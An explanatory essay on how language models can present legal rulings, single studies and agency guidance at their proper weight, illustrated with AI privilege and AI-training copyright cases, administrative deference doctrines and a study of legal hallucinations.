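# How language models should present non-binding rulings, single studies and agency guidance

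## What makes a source binding, persuasive or isolated

When language models answer legal, medical and scientific questions, they draw on court rulings, studies and official documents of very unequal standing. A supreme court precedent settles a question for the courts below it, but one trial judge's ruling, one study or one agency's guidance document does not settle a question, even when it bears directly on it. The evidential weight of a source is how far it settles the question it is cited for, given its kind and standing. An answer can describe a source accurately and still give it too much or too little weight.

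A model asked "Can prosecutors read the chats I had with an AI tool about my case?" might answer, "Yes. The law does not protect such chats. In United States v. Heppner (S.D.N.Y. 2026), the court rejected both attorney-client privilege and work product protection." It could instead answer, "Possibly. In Heppner, in February 2026, a federal trial judge in Manhattan let prosecutors read chats that a defendant had started with Claude without his lawyer's direction. The ruling binds only the parties, and other courts may follow it or reject it."

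Both answers cite a real ruling and report its outcome correctly. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered about thirty-one documents that recorded exchanges between Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that it did not protect these exchanges, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass user data to third parties, including government authorities. He read the work product doctrine as covering material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation, so it did not protect the documents either, since Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff added that he knew of no earlier case on the question, so the first answer is wrong to say "The law is".

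Human commentators have also overstated the ruling's reach. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) appeared three days after Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, and its title doesn't limit the claim to a court or type of case. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) objected that this sort of commentary, which treats any use of AI as automatically waiving privilege, "overstates the recent ruling". AALRR, a California law firm, gave a balanced account in one sentence of *Court Rules Client's AI Communications Were Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026), explaining that the decision does not control California courts but offers practical guidance.

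### Binding and persuasive authority

In common law countries such as the United States, courts give weight to earlier decisions on the same question. Binding authority is a legal source that a court must follow, while persuasive authority is one it may consider but is free to reject. The same ruling can be binding in one court and persuasive in another. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) explains that this depends on rank and geography. In the federal system, district courts (the trial courts) are at the bottom, courts of appeals are above them and the Supreme Court is at the top. A court of appeals binds the district courts inside its region but not those outside it. A district court's decision binds no other court and, according to a Supreme Court footnote in Camreta v. Greene (2011), does not bind even "the same judge in a different case" (reproduced in Alexi's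 *Is a federal district court judge's decision not binding precedent*).

Rakoff's opinion involves both persuasive and binding precedent. Heppner's lawyers relied on Shih v. Petal Card, a 2021 ruling in which a magistrate judge of the same district had protected material that a litigant prepared herself. Rakoff wrote that Shih "is not binding on this Court" and disagreed with it. He was not free to reject the precedent of the Second Circuit, the court of appeals above him, which had long described work product as material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, point out that a ruling for Heppner would have meant distinguishing or departing from that precedent. They quote the Second Circuit's statement that district courts are "obliged to follow our precedent", even precedent that may soon be overturned.

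These relations are regular enough to write down as mathematics. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, use two relations between courts: $\mathcal{H}$, where $c\,\mathcal{H}\,c'$ means that court $c$ ranks above court $c'$, and $\mathcal{B}$, where $c\,\mathcal{B}\,c'$ means that $c$ issues binding decisions for $c'$. For a common law system they require

$$\mathcal{H} \subseteq \mathcal{B} \subseteq \mathcal{H} \cup \mathcal{I},$$

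where $\mathcal{I}$ pairs each court with itself. Every court binds those ranked below it and, beyond that, can bind at most itself. An earlier case is then a binding precedent for a new one when it is relevant to the new case, came strictly before it, and came from a court that stands in relation $\mathcal{B}$ to the court now deciding. If a court with the power to do so has since overruled the earlier case, the binding force goes. Geography enters through the choice of pairs: the Second Circuit ranks above the federal trial courts of New York and not above those of Ohio. A federal district court ranks above no other court in the three layers and, after Camreta, does not bind itself either. The number of courts that Heppner binds is therefore zero, whatever one thinks of its reasoning.

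Not every sentence in a high court's ruling is binding. The holding, which is the part that decides the case, can bind later courts. Dicta are remarks the court did not need to reach its decision, and *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority* (Schafer, 2018) classes them as persuasive only. For example, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyer had told him to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have counted as the lawyer's agent and so fallen within the privilege. No lawyer had done so, and the result did not depend on the remark. A holding is also limited in scope. *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* (Law360) reports that the Third Circuit expressly said its copyright ruling against a legal research startup did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expect to test its reasoning in generative AI cases immediately. An answer that presented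 the ruling as settling copyright for chatbots would misstate what the court decided, even if it described the court's authority correctly.

Agency guidance is a public agency's statement of how it reads or intends to apply the law, issued without the procedure that would give it the force of law. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a recent example. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche directed federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of how it used AI and what the system did. By its own terms, the memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of record-keeping, so it would be false to report that federal law now requires companies to keep their AI logs. A company would still be unwise to ignore the memorandum, since it describes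 what prosecutors will look for.

Persuasive authority has only the force of its reasoning, which people can dispute. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed, while Langan and colleagues mostly defend it. A persuasive ruling is stronger when other courts agree with it. A single ruling or study that no other court or research group has yet confirmed is an isolated authority. Heppner was isolated on the day it appeared, by Rakoff's own account. By June 2026, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, had counted four civil decisions that protected AI-assisted litigation material as work product. They call Heppner "the lone outlier", but they think differing facts explain most of the gap. All four decisions concern work product, so they neither confirm nor contradict Rakoff's conclusion on attorney-client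 privilege. All four also come from trial-level courts: federal courts in Michigan and Colorado, the Texas Business Court, and the New York Supreme Court, which sits below the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals.

### One ruling and one study

A single study is to a body of research roughly what one ruling is to a line of precedent. Baude, Chilton and Malani draw this parallel in *Developing Systematic Reviews for Legal Research*. One study may have too little data to answer its question, and its conclusions may hold only in the circumstances where the researchers ran it. A systematic review, which gathers and appraises all the research on a question by a stated method, can give a more precise and widely applicable answer. They want lawyers to do something similar before saying what "the courts" hold, and *Making Doctrinal Work More Rigorous* sets out a four-step procedure for it.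 The danger in both fields is selective citation. Chin, Lagisz and Nakagawa warn that researchers can find and cite, perhaps without noticing, the studies that fit the view they already prefer. Similarly, someone who wanted to show that AI chats are unprotected could describe Heppner accurately and cite nothing else.

The comparison breaks down over where the weight comes from. Legal authority depends on rank and jurisdiction. Fifty district court rulings that agree with each other bind nobody, and one decision of a court of appeals settles the point for every district court in its region, well argued or not. Scientific weight depends on method and replication, meaning that other groups repeat the work and get the same result. No laboratory outranks another in the way that one court outranks another. If ten careful groups cannot reproduce a famous result, the result loses its weight, however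 prestigious the journal. A preprint, which is a research paper made public before peer review, may turn out to be sound, and a peer-reviewed paper may not. (Medicine has formal grades for how far to trust a body of research. They rate the evidence, and nobody's rank comes into it.)

Place and time also affect rulings and studies differently. A California court may reject what a Manhattan court decided, and the law then differs between the two places. A drug's effect does not change at a state line, although the patients in a trial may differ from the patient who is asking, much as the facts of one case differ from those of the next. A precedent is good law until a higher court overrules it, whereas a mistaken study was wrong from the day it came out. The warning "only one source" can therefore be fair in either field, but it requires different checks. For a ruling, the check is which court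 issued it and which courts must follow that court, while for a study it is how the researchers did the work and whether anyone has repeated it.

### Four separate questions

Discussions of unreliable AI answers tend to conflate four questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, how much authority it has, and how confident the model is in its statement. An answer can fail on any one of these even if it passes on the other three.

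*Existence.* Suppose an answer states that federal trial judges in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit, and cites a Second Circuit decision that the model has made up. The rule is correct and confidence in it is in order. The decision, if real, would support the rule and carry the weight claimed, but it does not exist. This is the best-known form of hallucination, a term for false statements by a model and, in some legal studies, also for false assertions that a source supports a statement. Courts have begun to make rules against it. Lee and colleagues describe a New York rule, in force since 1 June 2026, that requires practitioners to confirm that their filings contain no fabricated citations. A filing could meet that requirement and still fail on the other three questions.

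Citation faithfulness is whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it. Another answer correctly describes Heppner, a real case, as one trial ruling that other courts may reject, and it properly adds that the model is unsure of the point. But it cites the case for the proposition that chats are privileged when a lawyer directs the client to use the chatbot, which Judge Rakoff did not decide. He wrote only that this "might arguably" be so, about facts that were not before him.

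The first answer about the prosecutors misstates the ruling's weight by presenting one trial judge's decision as the law for everyone. The ruling exists and Rakoff did reject both protections, and confidence in those facts is fully justified.

Calibration is the match between the confidence attached to a model's answers and how often those answers are right, so a single answer isn't enough to judge it. If a model describes a hundred rulings, marks each description "99 percent sure" and gets seventy right, the stated confidence is too high even for the correct ones. One of the seventy might correctly describe Heppner as a trial ruling that binds no other court. The source exists, supports the claim and is given the right weight, but "99 percent" is still wrong because only 70 percent of the descriptions marked that way were right.

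People easily confuse a source's weight with the model's confidence, because words like "may" and "probably" can express doubt about either. A model can be quite certain that a source is weak, as it should be about the reach of a district court ruling, and unsure whether it remembers a strong source correctly. If a model relies on one ruling to say "the law is that AI chats have no protection", adding "I could be mistaken" doesn't fix the statement, because the reader will doubt the model's memory, which was accurate, and still take the ruling for a settled rule.

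In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search has fetched. Of the four questions, this helps most with existence, because the model has an actual document to cite. It helps much less with weight. A search on AI and privilege could well return the *National Law Review* article, and a model that relies on the headline will repeat the overstatement with a real link beneath it.

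### Overstatement and understatement

Overstatement means presenting a source as settling more than it does, and understatement means presenting it as settling less. Overstatement harms people who act on a rule that does not bind their court, or give up a right because of one. A Texas business that treated Heppner as binding might have handed over its ChatGPT conversations without objecting, even though a Texas judge protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations in June 2026. Prosecutors can also overstate a source. In a case whose opinion was published by the Kansas Courts, the State tried to save evidence from a phone search by arguing that the officer could rely in good faith on existing precedent, but the precedent it offered was a single federal trial ruling from 2007. The court answered that a decision by a single federal trial judge is not "binding precedent" for that purpose, and found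 no legal basis for the State's argument. In medicine, overstatement can harm a patient who stops an effective treatment because of one small study with a contrary result.

The harm from understating a source's authority is harder to notice. A defendant in a federal criminal case in Manhattan might read in a chatbot's answer that courts are divided on whether work product has to come from a lawyer or at a lawyer's request, and that the judge could go either way. But the Second Circuit has ruled on this point and the trial judge must follow it, so the defendant spends money on an argument the judge cannot accept. Calling Heppner "just one trial ruling" is accurate, but it is poor advice for someone under investigation in the same district who is about to type a defence strategy into a consumer chatbot. Advocate Magazine's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* neither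 overstates nor understates the ruling. It describes Heppner as a federal criminal decision on facts unusually bad for the privilege claim, but still warns lawyers that the opinion is serious and that their opponents will cite it.

Overstating and understating a source's authority are opposite errors, so general caution cannot correct both. A model that hedges every sentence will seldom overstate anything, but it will mislead anyone who asks about a point that a higher court or forty years of consistent trials have already settled.

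## Ranking a court ruling or a piece of agency guidance

Lawyers rank a ruling by working through a series of questions about it, and a model that cites the ruling needs the same answers:

1. Which court would hear the user's dispute, and whose law would it apply?
2. Which court issued the ruling?
3. Does that court bind the user's court?
4. Is the passage holding or dictum?
5. Did the court publish the opinion as precedent?
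6. What have later courts done with the ruling?
7. How many other courts agree, and do they agree for the same reasons?

A ruling that does not bind the user's court can still persuade it, and questions 4 to 7 then help to judge how much.

Authors have sued several AI companies for training language models on their books without permission. The companies argue that this is fair use, which in American copyright law allows some unlicensed copying, depending on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled on that defence within two days of each other. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria reached the same result for Meta's Llama models. Suppose a novelist in New York asks a chatbot in December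 2026 whether American law lets AI companies train on her books.

### Whether the ruling binds the user's court

Copyright is federal law, so the novelist's case would go to a federal district court in New York, and any appeal would go to the Second Circuit. Location alone does not always determine which court's rulings are binding. On a question of state law, such as the meaning of a publishing contract, even a federal judge follows the state's highest court. Nearly all patent appeals go to the Federal Circuit in Washington, wherever the trial took place.

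A ruling's rank depends on the court that issued it, regardless of the judge's standing. Stephanos Bibas sits on the Third Circuit, an appeals court, but he decided Thomson Reuters v. Ross, an earlier dispute over AI training, as a visiting trial judge in Delaware. His opinion, Bibas (2025), therefore has only the force of a district court ruling, and his colleagues on the Third Circuit later reviewed it.

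Alsup and Chhabria both ruled as judges of the Northern District of California. Whether their rulings bind anyone depends on stare decisis, the doctrine that courts follow earlier decisions. A court follows the decisions of courts above it (vertical stare decisis) and sometimes its own (horizontal stare decisis). A federal court of appeals normally decides cases in panels of three judges, and a published panel decision binds later panels of the same court. The court can also sit en banc, with all its judges together, and Wayne and colleagues explain that an en banc decision binds the panels as if it came from a higher court.

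Under stare decisis, one federal district judge's decision does not bind another. Lawyers cite the footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) for this rule. Its wording, which Alexi reproduces from a later California ruling, expressly covers judges in "the same judicial district" as well as judges elsewhere. District judges are equals, and none reviews another's work. If the first judge to decide a question bound all the rest, a party who lost that case and could not afford an appeal would have fixed the law for everyone else.

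The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied the same idea in *David Shelby v. M. Gelios, et al* (2010). A prisoner had challenged the practice of holding cellmates jointly responsible for contraband in a shared space, and a district judge in Colorado had taken a view that helped him. The judges answered that such a ruling "is not authoritative even within the rendering district". A trial ruling binds its own parties even though it doesn't make law, but the judges added that the Colorado outcome did not bind the prison officials because none of them had been a party to that case.

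Occasionally a trial court treats its own rulings as binding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010) describes an Ohio ruling, Kerr v. Hurd, in which the judge wrote that stare decisis bound the court to follow its own judgments. The judge relied on a 1927 New York decision, but the New York court discussed only comity, the courtesy by which judges of one district try not to contradict each other, and then declined to follow it. Comity makes a ruling from the same district a better predictor of the next ruling there than one from elsewhere, but a judge may set comity aside. A year after Kerr, the Supreme Court said in Camreta that a district judge's decision doesn't bind even the same judge in a later case.

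So neither Bartz nor Kadrey would bind the judge hearing the novelist's case, even if the novelist lived in San Francisco.

This result is specific to the American federal courts. In England and Wales, the High Court conducts many of the most important civil trials, and its rulings bind the county courts below it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, use those courts to show how ranking works as a filter. They start with six conflicting earlier cases that are relevant to a new case before the High Court. Two drop out because they came from county courts, whose decisions bind no other court, and a third drops out because the UK Supreme Court later departed from it. If the remaining three still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. In their earlier paper, Di Florio and colleagues also remove cases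 decided per incuriam, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. They treat the High Court as bound by its own decisions, a simplification that is open to doubt, and they note that some authorities limit this rule to cases the High Court hears on appeal.

Court rulings have a different formal status in civil-law countries. The French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case, so even a ruling of the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, does not formally bind lower courts in other disputes, though they usually follow it. A model that applies American labels to a question about French law would mislead readers by calling such a ruling either binding or merely optional.

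### Which passages and which opinions count

Kadrey shows why the fourth question matters even for a ruling that binds nobody. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, describes the decision as covering thirteen authors' books, on a record with no evidence of market harm. Chhabria thought Meta's use was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from that of the books, so the plaintiffs needed to win decisively on market harm, and they lacked the evidence to do so. He wrote in the opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), that the ruling established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had failed to build a record for the right one.

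He also wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The authors lost, so he did not need that remark to decide the case, which makes it dictum. An AI company citing the result and an author citing the warning can both quote Kadrey accurately, so the novelist needs to know which passage decided the case.

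The famous footnote in Camreta is probably also dictum by the same test. The Supreme Court had to decide whether officials who had won in the lower court could still ask it for review, and it could answer that without addressing the precedential force of trial rulings. Lower courts follow the footnote anyway, because it repeats the settled view of a standard treatise and because a judge who ignores a considered remark by the Supreme Court risks reversal. Dictum ranks below a holding but can still carry weight, depending on who wrote it and whether anybody disagrees.

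Publication, the fifth question, has a technical meaning. Federal courts of appeals designate more than four-fifths of their opinions as "unpublished" or "nonprecedential", usually because the judges think the case adds nothing to the law. The courts post these opinions online, and a federal rule lets lawyers cite those issued in 2007 or later, but they generally do not bind later panels. Shelby is unpublished, so the Seventh Circuit's statement in it about trial judges is only persuasive.

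A district court ruling binds no other judge, whether or not a publisher prints it. Kadrey and Bartz both appear in the Federal Supplement, a printed series of law reports. A formal citation such as "788 F. Supp. 3d 1026" shows where to find the opinion, but it looks much like the citation of an appeals decision, and a reader could easily take it for a sign of authority.

### Later history and agreement

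A court can later take away a ruling's legal force, as happened in Camreta. The Ninth Circuit had required officers to get a warrant or parental consent before interviewing children who might have suffered sexual abuse. The Supreme Court vacated that decision, which "no longer has any legal effect", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case* (2011). Vacating a decision is different from holding that it was wrong, and the Court did not rule on the warrant question. Anyone who finds the Ninth Circuit's opinion through a search will still see its reasoning and may see no sign that it was vacated.

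Trial judges can also change their minds before a case ends. In 2023, Bibas mostly refused to decide Ross without a trial. In February 2025 he revised that opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters, writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". A model that had learned only the 2023 ruling would have described the case wrongly after that.

Bartz ended in a settlement. Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training and against it on the more than seven million pirated books it had saved in a "central library". A trial on damages was due in December 2025, but the parties settled for $1.5 billion, and a different judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty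 Fees Appeal To 9th Circ.* reports an appeal, but two law firms brought it to get a share of the lawyers' fees. The fair use ruling is not on appeal, and because the case settled, the Ninth Circuit will probably never review it. A model given the words "Anthropic", "copyright" and "9th Circ." together might well report that the ruling is on appeal.

After the settlement, Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Reuters the court had ruled that training AI on books is fair use, "which remains the law today". This is true in the sense that no higher court has overturned Judge Alsup's ruling. But most readers will take it to mean that American law permits training on books, and one trial court ruling that no higher court has reviewed cannot establish that.

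Kadrey is still being litigated. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to let the Ninth Circuit decide early whether a company can claim fair use for downloading books from a pirate library because it later trains a model on them. He refused on 8 July, though he called the issue "a difficult one" and conceded that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026) reproduces the order. Chhabria expected to enter a final judgment in at least one of his Meta cases before long, and he wanted the appeals court to receive all the issues together. On 28 October he took over three more suits by authors against Meta as related to Kadrey, as PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports. Kadrey was then still in the trial court, but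 a final judgment could change that within weeks, so a model should search for the case's current status rather than rely on memory.

Counted by result, both rulings favour the AI companies, but they differ on pirated copies and market harm. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) describes the difference in method. Judge Alsup analysed three uses separately: training the models, scanning purchased books, and keeping pirated copies in a library. Judge Chhabria analysed only the final purpose, training, and treated the downloads as part of it. On market harm, Alsup compared the authors' complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since that also produces competitors. Chhabria, writing two days later, thought the comparison inapt because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works.

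### The Third Circuit's ruling and the answer for New York

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit decided the appeal in Ross. It was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). When that report appeared the next day, the outcome was public but the court was still keeping its reasoning under seal.

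A ruling's reasoning matters a great deal. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine for court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 legal memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The trial court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.*, wrote for the panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's use was not fair because it had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. She noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it returned passages from existing opinions and created no new text.

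Ross binds the federal trial courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, unless the full Third Circuit or the Supreme Court displaces it. Even there, a judge in a chatbot case could decide that the facts differ too much for Ross to apply. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the decision as a warning to chatbot makers. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and his title is a prediction about how other judges will extend the reasoning. An answer should separate that prediction, which may prove right, from what the Third Circuit decided.

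| Where the dispute is | What the trial judge must follow | What the judge may reject |
|---|---|---|
| New York (Second Circuit) | Supreme Court; Second Circuit, including Authors Guild v. Google | Bartz, Kadrey, Ross |
| Pennsylvania (Third Circuit) | Supreme Court; Third Circuit, including Ross on comparable facts | Bartz, Kadrey |
| California (Ninth Circuit) | Supreme Court; Ninth Circuit's earlier fair use rulings | Bartz, Kadrey, Ross |
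| Texas (Fifth Circuit) | Supreme Court; Fifth Circuit's earlier fair use rulings | Bartz, Kadrey, Ross |

New York is the most interesting row because the question is before a judge there. Sidney Stein of the Southern District is hearing a group of copyright suits against OpenAI, and the Copyright Alliance filed a brief in October supporting the copyright owners (Copyright Alliance, 2026). The brief is advocacy, but it shows how differently lawyers treat binding and non-binding rulings. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), the Second Circuit held that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable. That decision binds Stein, so the Alliance argues that the facts of AI training are different and that a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, has undermined the older fair use cases. Bartz and Kadrey don't bind him, so the Alliance can also argue that the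 judges in those cases got the law wrong.

A model should therefore tell the novelist that no court with authority over New York's federal judges is known to have decided whether training a generative model on books is fair use. Two trial judges in California have accepted the defence. One did so because the authors offered too little evidence, and the other held that keeping pirated copies was unlawful. An appeals court elsewhere has rejected the defence for a non-generative product that competed with its source. Judge Stein may consider these rulings but doesn't have to follow them. His own ruling will also be only a trial ruling until the Second Circuit reviews it.

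### Which agency documents have the force of law

Agencies publish far more text than courts do, and little of it is law, so the first step is to find out what procedure produced a document. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a federal agency that wants to create new legal duties to publish a proposal, take public comments, consider them and then issue a final rule. Lawyers call the result a legislative rule. If Congress gave the agency power to make it, the rule binds both the public and the agency until the agency changes it through the same procedure. These rules go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

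The Act exempts two kinds of document from that procedure, and most guidance is one or the other. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain what it thinks a statute or regulation already means, and a policy statement to announce how it plans to use a power it already has, for example which violations it will pursue first. The Justice Department's December 2026 memorandum on companies' AI records is close to a policy statement, since in it the department tells prosecutors what to look at when they evaluate a company.

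An agency can reverse guidance quickly because it doesn't have to ask for public comment first. In 2006 the Labor Department advised that mortgage-loan officers had no right to overtime pay under the existing regulations, and in 2010 it withdrew that view and adopted the opposite one. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court held that the department could do this without asking for comments, and repeated that interpretive rules lack the force of law. Checking for later changes is therefore at least as important for guidance as for rulings. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew sixty-seven guidance documents in one notice, and copies will keep appearing in searches for years.

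Many agencies label their guidance as nonbinding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of its guidance documents and explains that "should" means something is recommended but not required. Its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software set out which programs the agency regarded as medical devices. A developer who read the statute differently was free to argue for that reading. In January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance with a more relaxed version, although Congress had not changed the statute.

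A label is good evidence of a document's status, but it doesn't settle the matter. In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down Environmental Protection Agency guidance on monitoring air pollution, even though its closing paragraph said it was not binding. The judges found that officials were treating the guidance as mandatory when they dealt with permits, and ruled that an agency had to use the comment procedure to impose duties in that way. The sensible default for a model is to report the label and any evidence that the agency acts otherwise.

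### What courts still owe an agency's view

An agency's reading of the law can influence a court without binding it. The oldest of the three leading cases, Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), concerned employees of a Texas meatpacking plant who stayed on the premises at night in case of fire and wanted overtime pay for the waiting. The federal official in charge of wage law had published his views on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that such views do not control a judge but deserve weight according to how thorough and well reasoned they are and how consistent the agency has been. It called this the "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Under Skidmore, guidance is persuasive authority in much the same sense as a ruling from another circuit.

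For forty years, under Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

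Loper Bright overruled Chevron but left Skidmore in place. Where a statute expressly gives an agency a choice, for instance by telling it to define a term, a court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. The Court also said that earlier decisions made under Chevron remain precedents. If an appeals court upheld a particular agency rule in 1995 by deferring to the agency, that decision still binds the district courts below it, even though the appeals court could not use the same reasoning today. A model that answers "Chevron is dead, so the rule has no support" has overlooked such precedents, and one that recites Chevron as current doctrine has relied on an old source.

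Kisor v. Wilkie (2019) covers the narrower situation of an agency interpreting its own regulation. A Vietnam veteran had sought back payment of disability benefits, and the dispute was over what "relevant" records meant in a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. The Supreme Court kept a form of deference to such interpretations but limited when it applies. The regulation must remain genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation, and the agency's reading must be reasonable. That reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect considered judgment rather than a position invented for the lawsuit. Loper Bright was about statutes and did not overrule Kisor, so before ranking an interpretive document, a model has to identify whether the agency was interpreting a statute or its own regulation.

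### What guidance does in practice

Someone who asks about guidance usually wants to know what will happen to them, which depends only partly on the guidance's formal rank. Guidance is often the best available forecast of what an agency will do. FDA regulations allow staff to depart from a guidance document only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so a company that follows one can expect fewer difficulties with the agency, even though the document binds neither side. A company that ignores it may spend two years proving its legal position, even if that position is correct.

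Following guidance can also protect people, depending on the statute. Under federal wage law, an employer who relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the Wage and Hour Division has a defence against a claim for unpaid wages, even if a court later rejects the interpretation. Tax law gives less protection to people who rely on informal advice. The Internal Revenue Service announced in 2021 that reasonable, good-faith reliance on its published answers to frequently asked questions could help a taxpayer avoid penalties, but the taxpayer still owes the tax if an answer misstates the law. Before telling a user that they can rely on guidance, a model has to find out whether reliance would remove the liability or only the penalty.

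*Simplexity* (2017), by the American tax scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examines what happens when an agency simplifies such advice for the public. The title is their name for official explanations that make the law sound simple while leaving it as complicated as before. They found the IRS presenting contested points as clear rules, adding its own interpretations and leaving out exceptions. For example, IRS publications have told workers that they can deduct the cost only of clothes unsuitable for everyday wear, but courts have disagreed about whether suitability depends on the taxpayer's own way of life. In Pevsner v. Commissioner, a boutique manager who wore her employer's designer clothes only at work won on that question in the Tax Court and lost in the Fifth Circuit in 1980.

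Their *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) extends the argument to software. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers a series of questions and then gives an answer about their own situation. Blank and Osofsky compared some of its answers with the underlying law and found that some departed from it in the taxpayer's favour and others to the taxpayer's disadvantage. They think automation makes simplexity more powerful, because a personal answer feels more final than a paragraph in a booklet and the user sees even less of the law behind it. They closely analysed chosen examples, so their work shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

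The taxpayer carries most of the risk. The IRS can waive a penalty that results from its erroneous written advice, but only if the taxpayer specifically requested the advice in writing, and the agency warns users that the assistant's answers do not count as such advice. Wealthier taxpayers can get better protection by paying an adviser to read the cases and give a formal opinion. Blank and Osofsky regard this as a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

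They later studied automated guidance across federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. In 2022 the Conference issued a non-binding recommendation that, where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, agencies should be open about the limits of what their tools tell people and, where they can, give users access to the underlying legal materials.

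## How models misjudge legal authority

A model has to identify the court that issued a ruling before it can rank the ruling, and the chatbots of 2023 often did not. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models more than 800,000 questions about federal cases: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 published cases from each level of the federal courts, spread over years and regions, and asked for details including the deciding court, the author of the opinion and the central holding. The models had no search tool. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58 percent of the questions with a checkable answer, and Llama 2 did so on 88 percent.

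All four models are now obsolete, and these rates don't predict how a current system with a legal database will perform. The differences between courts are more useful, because they suggest which rulings a model is likely to remember badly. These are GPT-4's error rates on four of the tasks:

| What GPT-4 had to supply | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court that decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
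| Author of the opinion | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Citation | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Central holding (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The top row exaggerates the effect of rank. The question included the case's citation, which names a series of law reports, and each level of court has its own series. The Supreme Court's series covers only one court, but the appeals court series covers 13 and the district court series covers 94, so a random guess is less likely to be right at each lower level. A model that named the wrong district court could still identify the level of court from the citation. Naming the wrong appeals court is more serious. If a model mistakes a Sixth Circuit decision for a Second Circuit one, it will describe the ruling to a New York litigant as binding on the trial judge, who is actually free to reject it.

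The researchers had no answer key for central holdings, so they asked each question twice, with some randomness switched on, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. Two consistent answers can both be wrong, so the true error rates are probably higher than the table shows. This task also covered only a hundred cases per level.

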